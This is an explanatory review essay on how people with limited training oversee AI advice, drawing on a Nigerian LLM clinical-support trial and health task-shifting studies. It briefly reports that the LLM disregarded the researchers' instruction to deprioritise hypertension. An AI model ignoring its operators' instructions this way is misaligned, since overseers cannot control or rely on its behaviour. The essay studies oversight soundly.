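# Overseeing AI without the expertise it assumes: evidence from health task-shifting and AI trials

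## What an overseer with limited expertise is asked to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system's output and step in when the system goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using a system for a particular task, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The overseer is the person who sees the output and can accept, change or reject it. Designers and lawmakers usually have someone qualified in mind. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically domain experts or people specially trained to detect AI failures. The intended standard is the level of training or competence an overseer is assumed to have under the system's design, its label or the governing law. In many places, the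 people who use the system fall short of this standard. Most of the evidence on what happens then comes from health care, because clinics short of doctors have long given doctors' work to people with less training, and some now give those people AI advice too.

### A blood pressure reading in Kano

In the first half of 2025, community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, tried out a large language model (LLM), an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language. Community health workers give basic care, often far from a doctor, and have anything from weeks to a few years of training. The Kano workers hold a three-year diploma. After seeing a patient, the worker wrote up a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The LLM then commented, and the worker could revise the plan. Software that comments on or proposes a decision while a human keeps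 the final say is usually called decision support.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), who ran the trial, reproduces one of these comments. The patient had a painful joint in her right leg, and the health worker planned to give her naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Her blood pressure was high, at 163/107. The LLM advised measuring it again and, if it stayed high, starting or adjusting blood pressure treatment before giving any drug of naproxen's class, since such drugs can raise blood pressure further. It also recommended examining the joint more closely for swelling and redness, and monitoring her blood pressure closely if she needed the painkiller anyway.

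The health worker, with the patient still in the clinic, has to decide whether this objection is right. The point about naproxen is ordinary pharmacology. Much else depends on local facts. In their instructions to the LLM the researchers had noted that accurate vital signs are hard to get in this clinic, so 163/107 may be a bad reading, and that patients rarely come back, so "close monitoring" may not be possible. They had also told the LLM to bring up hypertension only alongside signs of severe heart disease, because it was a low priority. The reply put it first all the same. As for the health workers, their training for the study was to treat the feedback as possibly flawed and adopt only advice they agreed with, which helps only if they tend to agree with the right things. (Nobody was at risk from the answer. The health workers only drafted plans, and a physician then examined and treated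 every patient.)

People with far more training also disagreed about such cases. Academic doctors and the clinics' physicians rated plans made with and without the LLM's help for the same 59 patients. The academic doctors saw a clear improvement with the LLM, while the clinic physicians saw little or none. A manual review suggested that patients with uncontrolled hypertension accounted for the difference. The academic doctors may have known more about long-term risk, or the clinic physicians, having met the patients, may have had reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work. Any study of oversight needs a reference standard, meaning the judgement or test result used to decide whether an answer is right. Here, either group's ratings could reasonably serve as that standard, but they lead to different conclusions about how much the LLM helped.

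### Why the overseer may be unable to tell

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when ("epistemic access"), control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The Kano worker could rewrite the plan and presumably wished the patient well. Her knowledge of the situation is the weak point, and it can fall short for reasons that need different remedies.

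An overseer may know less than the intended user is expected to know. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes how much of Kenya's primary care falls to clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see patients without a doctor present, and often face complex decisions with no senior colleague to consult. If a product's label assumes a physician, they are below its standard. Training and supervision can narrow that gap. Changing the label can narrow it too, which is a reason to be careful with the concept. The Kano researchers wrote their instructions for health workers from the start, so on paper the workers were exactly the intended users. Lowering the standard in this way may be honest design, but it does not help anyone catch an error.

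Second, the AI may outperform her on the task. On written cases from Rwanda, leading LLMs scored 0.7 to 0.9 points above local clinicians on a five-point scale. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that this result is consistent with its own findings in Kenya. This gap is separate from the first, since a fully qualified physician can meet the intended standard and still do worse than the AI. A health worker well below that standard may also be right to overrule a poor system. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that developers build many AI systems to overcome the imperfections of human experts, who then end up overseeing those systems. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that let people supervise AI systems that outperform them on the task, which would take more than bringing the overseer up to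 a doctor's level.

The third possibility, which has little to do with expertise, is that the deciding fact may be missing from the record because nobody asked the patient or nobody wrote the answer down. Written test cases hide this problem, since whoever writes the case supplies the facts. Abaluck and colleagues investigated it by regenerating the LLM's comments from the physician's account of each patient's symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's. Advice about laboratory tests moved closer to what the physician had ordered, but on average more than one recommendation per patient would still have taken the plan further from the physician's. The researchers could not tell whether the physician's notes were also incomplete or the LLM interpreted them differently. More medical education helps only indirectly when information is missing. The health worker has to ask another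 question or take the blood pressure again, and being in the room with the patient gives her an advantage over the AI in doing so.

### Four outcomes and an error rate

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives the standard names for the two errors an overseer can make. Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. People with this bias use the suggestion, in a definition that Sterz and colleagues quote, "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A health worker also over-relies if she weighs wrong advice carefully but accepts it because she lacks the knowledge to see the flaw, and a warning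 against complacency will not help her.

A simple model combines these outcomes. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI's advice is wrong, a_w the chance that the overseer accepts wrong advice, and a_r the chance that she accepts right advice. When she rejects advice, she must come up with her own answer, which may also be wrong. Let u_w be her error rate after rejecting wrong advice and u_r her error rate after rejecting right advice.

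| AI advice | Overseer | Name | Share of all cases | Chance that the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Appropriate reliance | (1−e)a_r | 0 |
| Right | Rejects | Under-reliance | (1−e)(1−a_r) | u_r |
| Wrong | Accepts | Over-reliance | e·a_w | 1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Appropriate rejection | e(1−a_w) | u_w |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives the final error rate:

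e[a_w + (1−a_w)u_w] + (1−e)(1−a_r)u_r

For a yes-or-no question, the last column is simple, because rejecting wrong advice produces the right answer (u_w = 0) and rejecting right advice produces the wrong one (u_r = 1). With treatment plans, however, an overseer may see that a diagnosis is wrong but replace it with another wrong one, or replace a good plan with one that is just as good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is wrong in 8% of cases (e = 0.08). The overseer accepts 60% of wrong advice (a_w = 0.6) and 40% of right advice (a_r = 0.4). When she rejects advice, her own answer is wrong 50% of the time if the advice was wrong (u_w = 0.5) and 40% of the time if it was right (u_r = 0.4). In 1,000 cases, the AI gives wrong advice 80 times. She accepts it in 48 of these cases and rejects it in 32, and in 16 of those 32 her own answer is also wrong. The AI gives right advice in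 the other 920 cases. She accepts it in 368 and rejects it in 552, and she answers wrongly in about 221 of those 552. In total, about 285 answers are wrong (48 + 16 + 221), or about 28%.

The AI alone would have made 80 errors. If the overseer errs at the same rates without advice, she alone would have made 40 + 368 = 408, or about 41%. So the pair makes far fewer errors than the overseer alone but far more than the AI alone. The estimate for the overseer is a simplification. If she tends to reject advice when she has good grounds for her own view, she will err less often after a rejection than on cases in general.

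When does an overseer improve on the AI? The final error rate has to be below e. Subtract e[a_w + (1−a_w)u_w] from both sides, and note that 1 − a_w − (1−a_w)u_w is the same as (1−a_w)(1−u_w). What remains is

e(1−a_w)(1−u_w) > (1−e)(1−a_r)u_r

The left side counts the AI errors that she repairs, and the right side counts the errors that she introduces. In the example she repairs 16 per 1,000 cases and introduces 221. The condition is so hard to satisfy because of e. When the AI is seldom wrong, she has few errors to repair and many correct answers to spoil. With u_r still at 0.4, even an overseer who caught every wrong piece of advice and always replaced it with the right answer would have to accept more than 78% of the right advice to do any net good.

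A clinic with no doctor may care more about the other comparison, between the health worker with advice and the health worker without it. By the same algebra, the advice helps her when the errors of her own that it corrects, (1−e)a_r·u_r, exceed the errors it talks her into, e·a_w(1−u_w). In the example, these are 147 and 24 per 1,000, so the advice helps her even though she fails as a safeguard against the AI's errors. In *Task-sharing with artificial intelligence*, an essay on emergency units in sub-Saharan Africa, Lamanna (2021) raises the ethical question of whether trials should compare AI-guided care with existing care or with care in a unit run by experienced clinicians.

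Over-reliance accounts for only 48 of the 285 wrong answers behind the 28% error rate, even though the overseer accepts most of the wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of the research literature. Human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, which is a sign of too little reliance, but the usual definitions lead researchers to diagnose too much. The paper separates the loss due to following the AI too often or too seldom overall from the loss due to failing to tell good advice from bad. In the model, an overseer who cannot tell them apart at all accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, a. Her final error rate is a·e + (1−a) times her error rate alone, where e is the AI's error rate. This is a weighted average of the two error rates, so it can never be lower than the smaller one. The overseer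 in the example accepts 41.6% of all advice. If she had accepted the same share at random, her error rate would have been 27.2%, slightly lower than it was using her own judgement.

Acceptance rates also mix people who already held the AI's view with people who changed their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone gives up a correct first answer for wrong advice, which excludes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. This narrower measure is better for working out how the AI affected people's judgement, but for patient safety it matters to count every acceptance of wrong advice, because the wrong plan goes ahead in both cases. The narrower measure requires recording a first answer before the advice appears, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did.

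### What the formula leaves out

Real advice usually contains more than one recommendation, and an overseer can accept some and reject others. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) links the idea of accepting or rejecting advice as a whole to experiments with AI systems that predict a single label. The Kano comment contained several recommendations, and a health worker could reasonably measure the blood pressure again and still prescribe naproxen.

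The formula also counts all errors alike. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), reviewers of an LLM in Kenyan clinics rated 37 of 115 potentially harmful recommendations as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Guo and colleagues instead score decisions by their payoff. In the invented example, the overseer introduces about 14 errors for each one she repairs, so she would break even on harm if the repaired errors were on average about 14 times as harmful as the introduced ones. That could well be the case if she stops a few dangerous prescriptions but causes many unnecessary blood tests. A study that reports only error rates cannot show whether it is.

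The error rate e is an average, so it can hide a group of cases on which the AI does much worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of the 1,000 cases are unusual and the AI is wrong on 30 of them, while it is wrong on 50 of the 950 ordinary ones. The overall rate is still 8%, but nobody should leave the unusual cases to this AI. If the overseer could recognise those 50 cases, send them to a doctor who gets five wrong, and accept the AI's advice on the rest, the total would fall from 80 errors to 55. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise when a set condition is met. To escalate these cases, the overseer needs to recognise that they are unusual but doesn't need to know the right answer to any of them. Whether people with limited training can do this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a rare disease that looks strange and one that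 looks like malaria.

Finally, a patient cannot learn from an error rate who is responsible for a decision. Even if the AI alone would make fewer mistakes, a clinic might still want a person to decide, and European law requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. But naming a person does not by itself make it fair to hold her responsible. According to Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control together, so it would be hard to justify blaming a health worker who could not have known that the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues think oversight fails most seriously when people are given responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

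### Task-shifting as a comparison

Medicine has long used task-shifting, which means moving a task from more highly trained workers to less trained ones, with training and supervision. (Some prefer "task-sharing" where specialists and non-specialists work as a team and stay in contact.) *Perspectives of health workers engaging in task shifting to deliver health care* (Coales, Jennings and colleagues, 2023) brings together 54 studies of health workers' views of the practice and also summarises the evidence on its results. It reports that, with preparation and specialist supervision, non-specialists can screen patients, prescribe drugs, carry out simple surgical procedures and deliver brief psychological therapies, and that well-designed, well-resourced programmes have improved patients' health and saved money.

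The task-shifting record is useful because it covers decades of measured work by health workers with limited training in real jobs. Research on reliance on AI has little comparable evidence. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to their expertise. Task-shifting has also gone wrong often enough to learn from. Coales and colleagues link poorly resourced programmes, especially those where staff take on tasks informally to get through the day, to unsafe practice and burnout. Comparing good programmes with bad ones can show the effect of arrangements such as clear rules for escalation and supportive supervision (regular observation, feedback and joint problem-solving rather than inspection alone).

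The most basic objection to the comparison is that supervision runs the other way. In task-shifting, a specialist checks the less trained worker, whereas the health worker in Kano had to check advice from an AI system built to fill the specialist's role. Lamanna's essay shows how easily these roles can be reversed. It proposes teams of four lay workers who take histories, perform procedures and give drugs under an AI system's direction, and it lists workers' failure to follow the AI's recommendations among the risks to reduce. But an overseer's job is sometimes to refuse a recommendation. Lamanna does want the system to have a low threshold for calling in an experienced clinician, and concedes that this might save clinicians little work.

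A supervised worker is also easier to correct than an AI system. A nurse can ask her why she chose naproxen, watch her examine the next patient, and retrain her if necessary. Most of her mistakes are ones the nurse has seen before and may have made herself. AI errors can be stranger. In the Kenyan records, an LLM expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Developers can change an AI system, and a successful fix reaches every clinic at once, unlike a training course. But the clinic usually cannot make the change, and LLMs do not always follow instructions, as the Kano researchers found after telling theirs to give hypertension a low priority.

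The tasks also differ. Programmes tend to shift routine work that a protocol can cover and a short course can teach. Judging an objection to one's own treatment plan is closer to the work those programmes leave to doctors. If lay workers manage hypertension well under a nurse's supervision, that is good evidence that they can learn and follow the protocol, but much weaker evidence that they would notice when an AI system's advice was wrong.

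## Nurses and lay workers doing specialists' tasks: what supervision changes

Programmes that move doctors' work to nurses, or nurses' work to aides, usually introduce training, a protocol, referral rules and supervision together. People close to these programmes consider the supervision very important. Ingenhoff, Munana and colleagues (2023), in *Principles for task shifting hypertension and diabetes screening and referral*, interviewed patients, community health workers and health professionals in rural Uganda before a screening programme began. All three groups wanted a clear supervision structure, and some patients asked for random visits to check on the workers. But we can't tell from a programme's success whether supervision helped, because the other parts of the programme could explain the result.

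### HIV treatment in nurses' hands

In the 2000s South Africa had too few doctors to start every eligible HIV patient on antiretroviral therapy (ART), the combination of drugs that suppresses the virus, and many patients died waiting. Two large trials tested whether nurses could take over part of the doctors' work.

The CIPRA-SA trial randomly assigned 812 patients at two primary-care clinics to monitoring by a nurse or a doctor. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient died, the drugs did not control the virus, side effects forced a long break, or the patient dropped out or kept missing appointments. *Nurse versus doctor management of HIV-infected patients receiving antiretroviral therapy (CIPRA-SA)* (2010) reports failure in 192 of 404 patients under nurses (48%) and 179 of 408 under doctors (44%). The hazard ratio, which compares how fast failures occurred in the two groups, was 1.09,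 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.33. This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether nurses were worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance, here a hazard ratio of 1.40. The interval's upper limit was below that margin, so nurse monitoring was non-inferior, though a failure rate a third higher than the doctors' would still fit the data. Ten patients died under nurses and 11 under doctors.

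The nurses had a good deal of help. A doctor started every patient's treatment before randomisation, according to aidsmap's *Nurse management of ART matches doctor care in South African trial*, and patients with newly diagnosed opportunistic infections could not join. Ian Sanne, the principal investigator, says in Health-e News' *Nurses can also do ART* (2010) that the nurses had about two weeks of lectures, then three to six months of clinical training at a trial site. The clinicians who taught them stayed on call throughout to answer questions, according to Pambazuka News' *South Africa* (2010).

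The doctors in the trial were newly qualified, knew as little about ART as the nurses did, and took the same training, so the trial does not show that nurses match experienced HIV doctors. Doctors reported more of the severe side effects that led to a change of dose or drug. They may have been quicker to notice these side effects or quicker to act on them, but treatment failures from side effects were almost equal (68 under nurses, 66 under doctors).

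*Task shifting of antiretroviral treatment from doctors to primary-care nurses* (Fairall, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012) reports STRETCH, a trial of nurse prescribing in 31 clinics in South Africa's Free State province. The trial assigned 16 clinics to the new programme and 15 to usual care, in which only doctors could prescribe the drugs. Nurses in the programme clinics attended at least four training sessions, taught by nurse managers who had taken an extra course of two and a half days. They worked from guidelines with algorithms for starting treatment, monitoring it and recognising patients who needed a doctor. A nurse could treat only patients who met set criteria, and only doctors could change a prescription or use second-line drugs. Nurses first took over repeat prescriptions and later began starting new patients on treatment, at a pace that each clinic chose, although nurses in two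 clinics never started new patients.

Repeat prescribing went well. After a year, the drugs were suppressing the virus in 71% of 3,029 patients in the programme clinics and 70% of 3,202 in the others. The difference, including its margin of error, was within the six-point limit the researchers had set for calling the two results equivalent.

The result for patients who had not yet started treatment is harder to interpret. During follow-up, 997 of 5,390 patients died in the programme clinics and 747 of 3,862 in the comparison clinics (hazard ratio 0.94, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.15). But nurses started only 965 (26%) of the 3,712 patients who began ART in the programme clinics, and doctors started the rest. Many nurses hesitated to start treatment when they could refer the patient instead. Other problems were that the province ran out of money for the drugs for three months and was sending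 more doctors to the comparison clinics. NEJM Clinician wrote in a commentary on the trial that the safety of nurse-led initiation "remains a question", which seems fair, since doctors made about three-quarters of the decisions to start treatment.

STRETCH also provides some evidence on whether nurses notice problems. The programme clinics found tuberculosis in 20% of the patients who were not yet on ART, against 13% in the comparison clinics. Among patients already on ART, 5% had a change of drugs, against 2%. Nurses could not make that change themselves, so presumably they saw that a treatment was failing or causing harm and sent the patient to a doctor. The extra changes do not look like false alarms, because about the same share of the patients who switched regimens in each group had first tested positive for virus in the blood (77% and 74%). Noticing that a treatment needs changing is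 more like overseeing an AI system than repeat prescribing is, since the nurse had to doubt a choice made by someone better qualified, although she had a laboratory result and a written rule to help her.

### Antenatal advice from picture cards

Nurse aides in Benin have far less training than South African nurses. They have no formal health education and learn on the job from nurse-midwives, who train for three years. In *Task shifting in maternal and newborn care*, Jennings, Yebadokpo and colleagues (2011) had aides take over counselling pregnant women in seven public maternity units. Aides and nurse-midwives both took a three-day course and used the same 11 picture cards, but the aides' course went more slowly and was in Fon, the local language. Before the study began, a trainer or adviser visited each unit, watched consultations and gave immediate feedback. After that, the nurse-midwives,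 whose course had included some teaching on supervision, provided backup.

Observers sat in on consultations with 409 women and ticked off the recommended messages. Women with an aide received 80% of the messages, and women with a nurse-midwife received 75%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points worse with aides to 11 points better, which met the non-inferiority margin of ten points. The result for newborn care was inconclusive (62% with aides against 69% with nurse-midwives, with an interval from 23 points worse to 8 better).

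The averages hide some large gaps. Aides advised 47% of women to arrange for a skilled birth attendant, while nurse-midwives advised 72%. For planning for an emergency, the figures were 69% and 81%. Jennings and colleagues think the language of the cards may explain these lapses, because the messages about preparing for birth appeared only as French text on the back and some aides read little French. This can explain only part of the lapses, since the aides did about as well as the nurse-midwives on the other five of these messages.

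The study was not randomised. The researchers observed the nurse-midwives first and the aides after the handover, so any other change in the units during that time would have affected the comparison. The measure is also narrow for judging oversight, because an aide who repeated every message on the cards would score full marks even if she missed a danger sign in the woman in front of her.

### How much supervision adds

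None of these studies varied supervision while keeping everything else the same. The best source for that is *Effectiveness of strategies to improve health-care provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2018), which covers 337 studies of 118 strategies in low- and middle-income countries. It measures each effect in percentage points, as the improvement in the group that got the strategy minus the improvement in the control group. For example, if correct treatment rises from 40% to 60% of patients in supervised clinics and from 40% to 48% in control clinics, the effect of supervision is 12 points.

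| Strategy | Comparisons | Median effect (points) | Middle half of results | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 78 | 10.3 | 6.1 to 20.7 | Low |
| Supervision alone | 16 | 14.8 | 6.2 to 25.2 | Moderate |
| Training and supervision | 26 | 18.0 | 6.0 to 25.2 | Very low |
| Printed information or job aid alone | 8 | 1.4 | −4.8 to 6.2 | Moderate |
| Group problem-solving alone | 12 | 28.0 | 12.1 to 41.7 | Low |
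| Group problem-solving and training | 4 | 56.0 | 40.9 to 68.6 | Moderate |
| Training alone, lay workers | 4 | 2.4 | −1.1 to 7.4 | Low |

All rows except the last concern professionals such as nurses and doctors. Supervision alone looks somewhat better than training alone. Together they bring a gain of 18 points, less than the 25-point sum of their separate effects. The same review also includes a statistical model that estimates each component's contribution after accounting for the others. The estimates are 6.4 points for training, 13.6 for group problem-solving and 1.0 for supervision, with a confidence interval for supervision that includes zero (−1.8 to 3.9).

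That is surprisingly small next to 14.8, partly because the 2018 category combined ordinary supervisory visits with audits of workers' records, peer review and other methods. *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices* (Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 2022) separated these using the same database. Ordinary supervision on its own improved practice by a median of 10.7 points in nine comparisons. When programmes added it to training or other measures, it brought only 4.1 points more, in four comparisons ranging from 0 to 7.1. Task-shifting nearly always starts with training, so the smaller figure is more relevant.

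Job aids used alone had almost no effect. This is consistent with the Benin study, where the cards came with a course and a visit. Computerised decision aids and text reminders had an equally small effect when used alone (1.0 points in four comparisons). The review's search ended in 2016, before today's LLMs existed, but its findings are a reason not to expect much from on-screen advice alone.

The medians predict little about any particular clinic, because results varied more within a strategy than between strategies. About 59% of the 337 studies had a high or very high risk of bias, and more than a third of those that gave a duration followed workers for three months or less. For training combined with supervision, the pattern of results also suggested that some disappointing studies were never published. The evidence on lay workers is thinner still. The 2022 analysis found only four eligible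 studies of supervising them, with results too varied to summarise. *Examining the evidence for best practice guidelines in supportive supervision* (Abujaber, Vallières and colleagues, 2022) found 11 studies of lay workers in humanitarian emergencies. None directly compared types of supervision, and one compared training with and without supervision.

### What happens during a visit

Hill, Dumbaugh and colleagues (2014), in *Supervising community health workers in low-income countries*, list the usual components of supportive supervision as record review, observation, performance monitoring, constructive feedback, joint problem-solving and focused teaching, but programmes differ greatly in which of these they provide. Only one of the 22 studies in their review was of high quality, and only two concerned community health workers.

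Their evidence suggests that more supervision visits help little if the visits are poor. In the one randomised trial of frequency that they found, a family planning programme in Brazil cut visits from monthly to quarterly without harming client numbers or staff turnover. The average visit had included 59 minutes collecting statistics and only six discussing performance, so the cut removed little supervision. In the Philippines, more frequent visits were associated with better midwife performance only where the programme had also improved the supervision itself.

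Deussom, Mwarey and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of performance-enhancing health worker supervision approaches*, report better productivity and performance in 23 of 31 schemes with monthly visits but in only one of four with quarterly visits. This is weak evidence against the previous point, because the review included only studies with positive results and four schemes are too few for a reliable comparison. The review is useful for describing successful supervision (22 of the 57 schemes centred on continuous quality improvement, for instance), but it cannot show how often similar schemes fail. Better evidence that frequency matters comes from a trial with lay workers, cited by Rowe and colleagues in the 2022 analysis, in which monthly supervision outperformed supervision every two months by 7.5 points. Frequency may matter more for people with little training, though a single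 trial is not enough to establish that.

The 2022 analysis compared studies by what supervisors did. Effects were 14 to 21 points larger where supervisors worked through problems with the health workers, and 9 to 12 points larger where the supervisors were themselves supervised. Checklists and an explicit feedback step were each associated with gains of 4 to 9 points, but these estimates could not be distinguished from chance. Feedback on a worker's own records did better when researchers tested it directly. In four comparisons, auditing the records and delivering the results in person produced a median gain of 15 points over controls. No one has tested the effect of direct observation separately in this way. Observation is awkward to arrange, and Hill and colleagues mention supervisors who travelled to a clinic to observe and found hardly any patients there.

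I would be wrong to treat problem-solving as a proven ingredient on this basis.

The analysis accepted weaker statistical evidence than usual (p-values up to 0.10), and Rowe and colleagues describe it as a way to screen hypotheses. Programmes whose supervisors solve problems with their staff may also be better run in other respects. Group problem-solving among health workers was the strongest single strategy in the 2018 review, but its estimated effect fell from 28 points to 12 when the reviewers counted every study that used it, alone or in combination.

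Evaluations of the full supportive package are also scarce; Hill and colleagues found two. In Benin, three years after a programme for sick children began, the share of children who received recommended care was 27 percentage points higher with supportive supervision than with routine supervision. The trial began as randomised, but slow implementation forced the researchers to use non-randomised controls. In India, the performance scores of immunisation workers rose by 36% in 18 months, but the study had no control group and the supervisors did the scoring.

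### Lay counsellors rating each other in Goa

All of this assumes that someone more expert is available to supervise. A programme in Goa, India, tried to rely less on experts by having lay counsellors assess each other. Singla, Weobong and colleagues (2014), in *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries*, followed 19 of these counsellors, who treated harmful drinking and severe depression in primary health centres. None had a health qualification, but they averaged 15 years of education and had been selected from 188 applicants. Of those applicants, 31 completed a three-week course with role-plays and a 150-question exam (pass mark 80%). Nineteen then began an internship of about four months, treating patients under expert supervision, and 12 of them reached the standard needed to continue.

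Each week a small group listened to a complete recording of one counselling session, which lasted 43 minutes on average. The counsellor on the recording had already rated the session alone. Everyone in the group rated it independently before discussing it. They scored each item from 0 ("not done") to 4 ("excellent"). The scale had ten items on general skills, such as showing empathy and asking open questions, plus 22 items for the drinking treatment or 15 for the depression treatment. An expert led the discussions during the internship. After the internship, the counsellors took turns leading them, while experts continued to rate the recordings.

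Across 189 sessions, the counsellors' ratings moved closer to the experts'. During the internship, their average scores were 0.16 to 0.24 points above the experts', depending on the part of the scale. Between November 2013 and February 2014, the gap was 0.08 to 0.12 points and no longer statistically significant. Counsellors were less reliable when rating their own work, and for the drinking treatment they still rated themselves 0.30 points higher than the experts did.

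In the Goa study, lay counsellors rated each other's sessions more generously than experts did on every part of the scale at every stage. Singla and colleagues conclude that the counsellors can learn to assess sessions as well as experts, but their data support a weaker claim. A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, and the Goa study, unlike the Benin study, did not set a margin in advance to account for this.

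A more serious problem is that two raters can have similar averages and still disagree about particular sessions. In the final stage, the experts' lowest score for general skills was 1.60, while the counsellors' lowest was 2.08. The counsellors must therefore have rated the experts' lowest-scoring session at least 0.48 points higher than the experts did. Averaging several counsellors' scores pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, which may explain some of the difference. But the ratings diverged on the worst sessions, which are largely what supervisors are there to catch.

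The experts were an imperfect reference standard. When two of them rated the same depression session, their agreement was about 0.6 on a measure where 1 is perfect, roughly the same as among counsellors. Everyone knew whose session they were rating, and the weaker counsellors had left by the later stages. Hill and colleagues also worry that in peer supervision generally, workers may not recognise weaknesses they share.

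Even so, the Goa programme is the closest of these to overseeing an AI system, because its lay counsellors had to judge somebody else's performance. They learned to do this by using a scale that split a large judgement into small ones, and by comparing their ratings with an expert's for months. Training for people who check AI advice could include both methods. The counsellors also had the advantage of delivering the same treatments themselves every week. People who check AI advice may lack such experience, for example when a health worker judges advice about a drug she has never prescribed.

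The counsellors liked the arrangement. In group discussions, some complained of "too much criticism" from experts and said that peer groups built their confidence. That is good for morale but is not evidence of accuracy. Later Indian projects have kept parts of the method. The protocol *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of a community intervention in enhancing access to care* includes *Sangath*-style peer groups, and its counsellors get five days of training and start by treating two patients under supervision. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the peer-delivered Thinking Healthy Programme* describes a plan for India in which experts rate 5% of recorded sessions.

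### Supervision outside the trials

The evidence does not show that supervision makes task-shifting safe. Most of the studies in the reviews measured how often workers followed recommended practice, which indicates harm only indirectly. And even with the median gain of 10.7 percentage points from supervision, a clinic that had treated 40% of its patients correctly would still treat about half incorrectly.

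Successful trials also had more support than ordinary programmes can count on. CIPRA-SA provided months of clinical training and kept the teachers on call. In STRETCH, a trial coordinator experienced in HIV care visited every programme clinic, and 24 doctors backed up 103 prescribing nurses. Fairall and colleagues warn that nurse prescribing could work less well without enough clinical and management support. Hill and colleagues report that routine supervision is often irregular, unsupportive or missing, and cite a study in Ghana where only 15% of workers felt supported by their supervisor. Deussom and colleagues reviewed 57 successful schemes, of which outside donors or non-governmental organisations paid for 44 and a national budget paid for one. The 2022 analysis by Rowe and colleagues puts the median cost of supervision at $46 per worker per visit, based on the five studies with usable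 figures. At that price, monthly visits to 100 workers would cost about $55,000 a year.

Little is known about the effects of reducing supervision. Only one of the 81 studies in that analysis withdrew supervision from some workers while continuing it for others. Cutting visits did no harm in the Brazilian programme, but those visits had included little supervision to begin with.

The evidence from South Africa is less controlled. In 2010 the country began letting nurses start and manage ART nationwide. *Clinical Mentorship of Nurse Initiated Antiretroviral Therapy in Khayelitsha, South Africa* lists a lack of mentorship for newly trained nurses among the causes of the inefficiency that followed, and *Clinical mentoring to improve quality of care provided at three NIM-ART facilities* describes long queues and overburdened staff. Yet patients seem to have done well where researchers measured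 outcomes. *Treatment Outcomes and Costs of Providing Antiretroviral Therapy* compared matched patients at a primary health clinic and a hospital HIV clinic. After a year, 76.5% of the primary clinic's patients were alive and in care, compared with 74.2% of the hospital's, at little more than half the cost per patient. The study covered only one clinic of each kind and does not show how much supervision the nurses had.

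HIV care also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on a supervisor, because a viral load test shows whether the treatment is working, provided that someone orders it. In STRETCH, at least a third of newly treated patients had no result on record. A health worker in Kano who accepts poor advice about a painful joint has no such test to check it against, and her patient may never come back to tell her how it went.

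## Malaria tests and tuberculosis slides: catching errors by built-in checks and sampling

The rapid test for malaria has a built-in check that needs no supervisor or laboratory. The health worker pricks the patient's finger, puts a little blood and a few drops of liquid into a small plastic cassette, and waits at least 15 minutes with a common brand. A test line appears if the blood contains certain proteins from the malaria parasite. A second line, the control line, should appear whether or not the patient has malaria, because it depends only on the liquid and chemicals having worked. If the control line is missing, the test has failed and the worker must repeat it, even if she can see a test line. She can catch this failure without medical knowledge, as long as she remembers to look for the control line.

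The control line does not show that the test would turn positive for an infected patient. Workers can check this with *positive control wells*, which provide a sample that must turn a working test positive. *Prototype Positive Control Wells for Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests* describes a six-month trial with 557 health workers in Laos and Uganda, most of them community workers. Participants could prepare the wells, read the results and report poor-quality tests.

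### Reading the lines

Counihan, Harvey and colleagues (2012), in *Community Health Workers Use Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests (RDTs) Safely and Accurately*, followed 65 community health workers in Zambia after half a day's training. At each visit the workers read photographs of ten test cassettes. A year after training, they correctly read 90.5% of the positive tests, 94.7% of the negative ones and 96.5% of the invalid ones. At three months, more workers misread a cassette with a test line but no control line than a blank one, but by twelve months the difference was no longer significant. They had more trouble with faint test lines, where correct readings rose to 96.7% at six months and then fell to 76.7% at twelve. As far as the researchers knew, no clinic or district supervisor had visited the workers in that time.

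Results were similar in two other photograph tests, where more participants recognised an invalid test than read faint lines correctly. *Evaluation of malaria rapid diagnostic test (RDT) use by community health workers* reports that all 103 participants in western Kenya recognised an invalid test, but only 76 read both faint positives correctly. In *SMS photograph-based external quality assessment*, 91.6% of 2,344 health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo recognised the invalid test, but only 54.8% chose the right answer for a faint line, and 29.1% called it negative.

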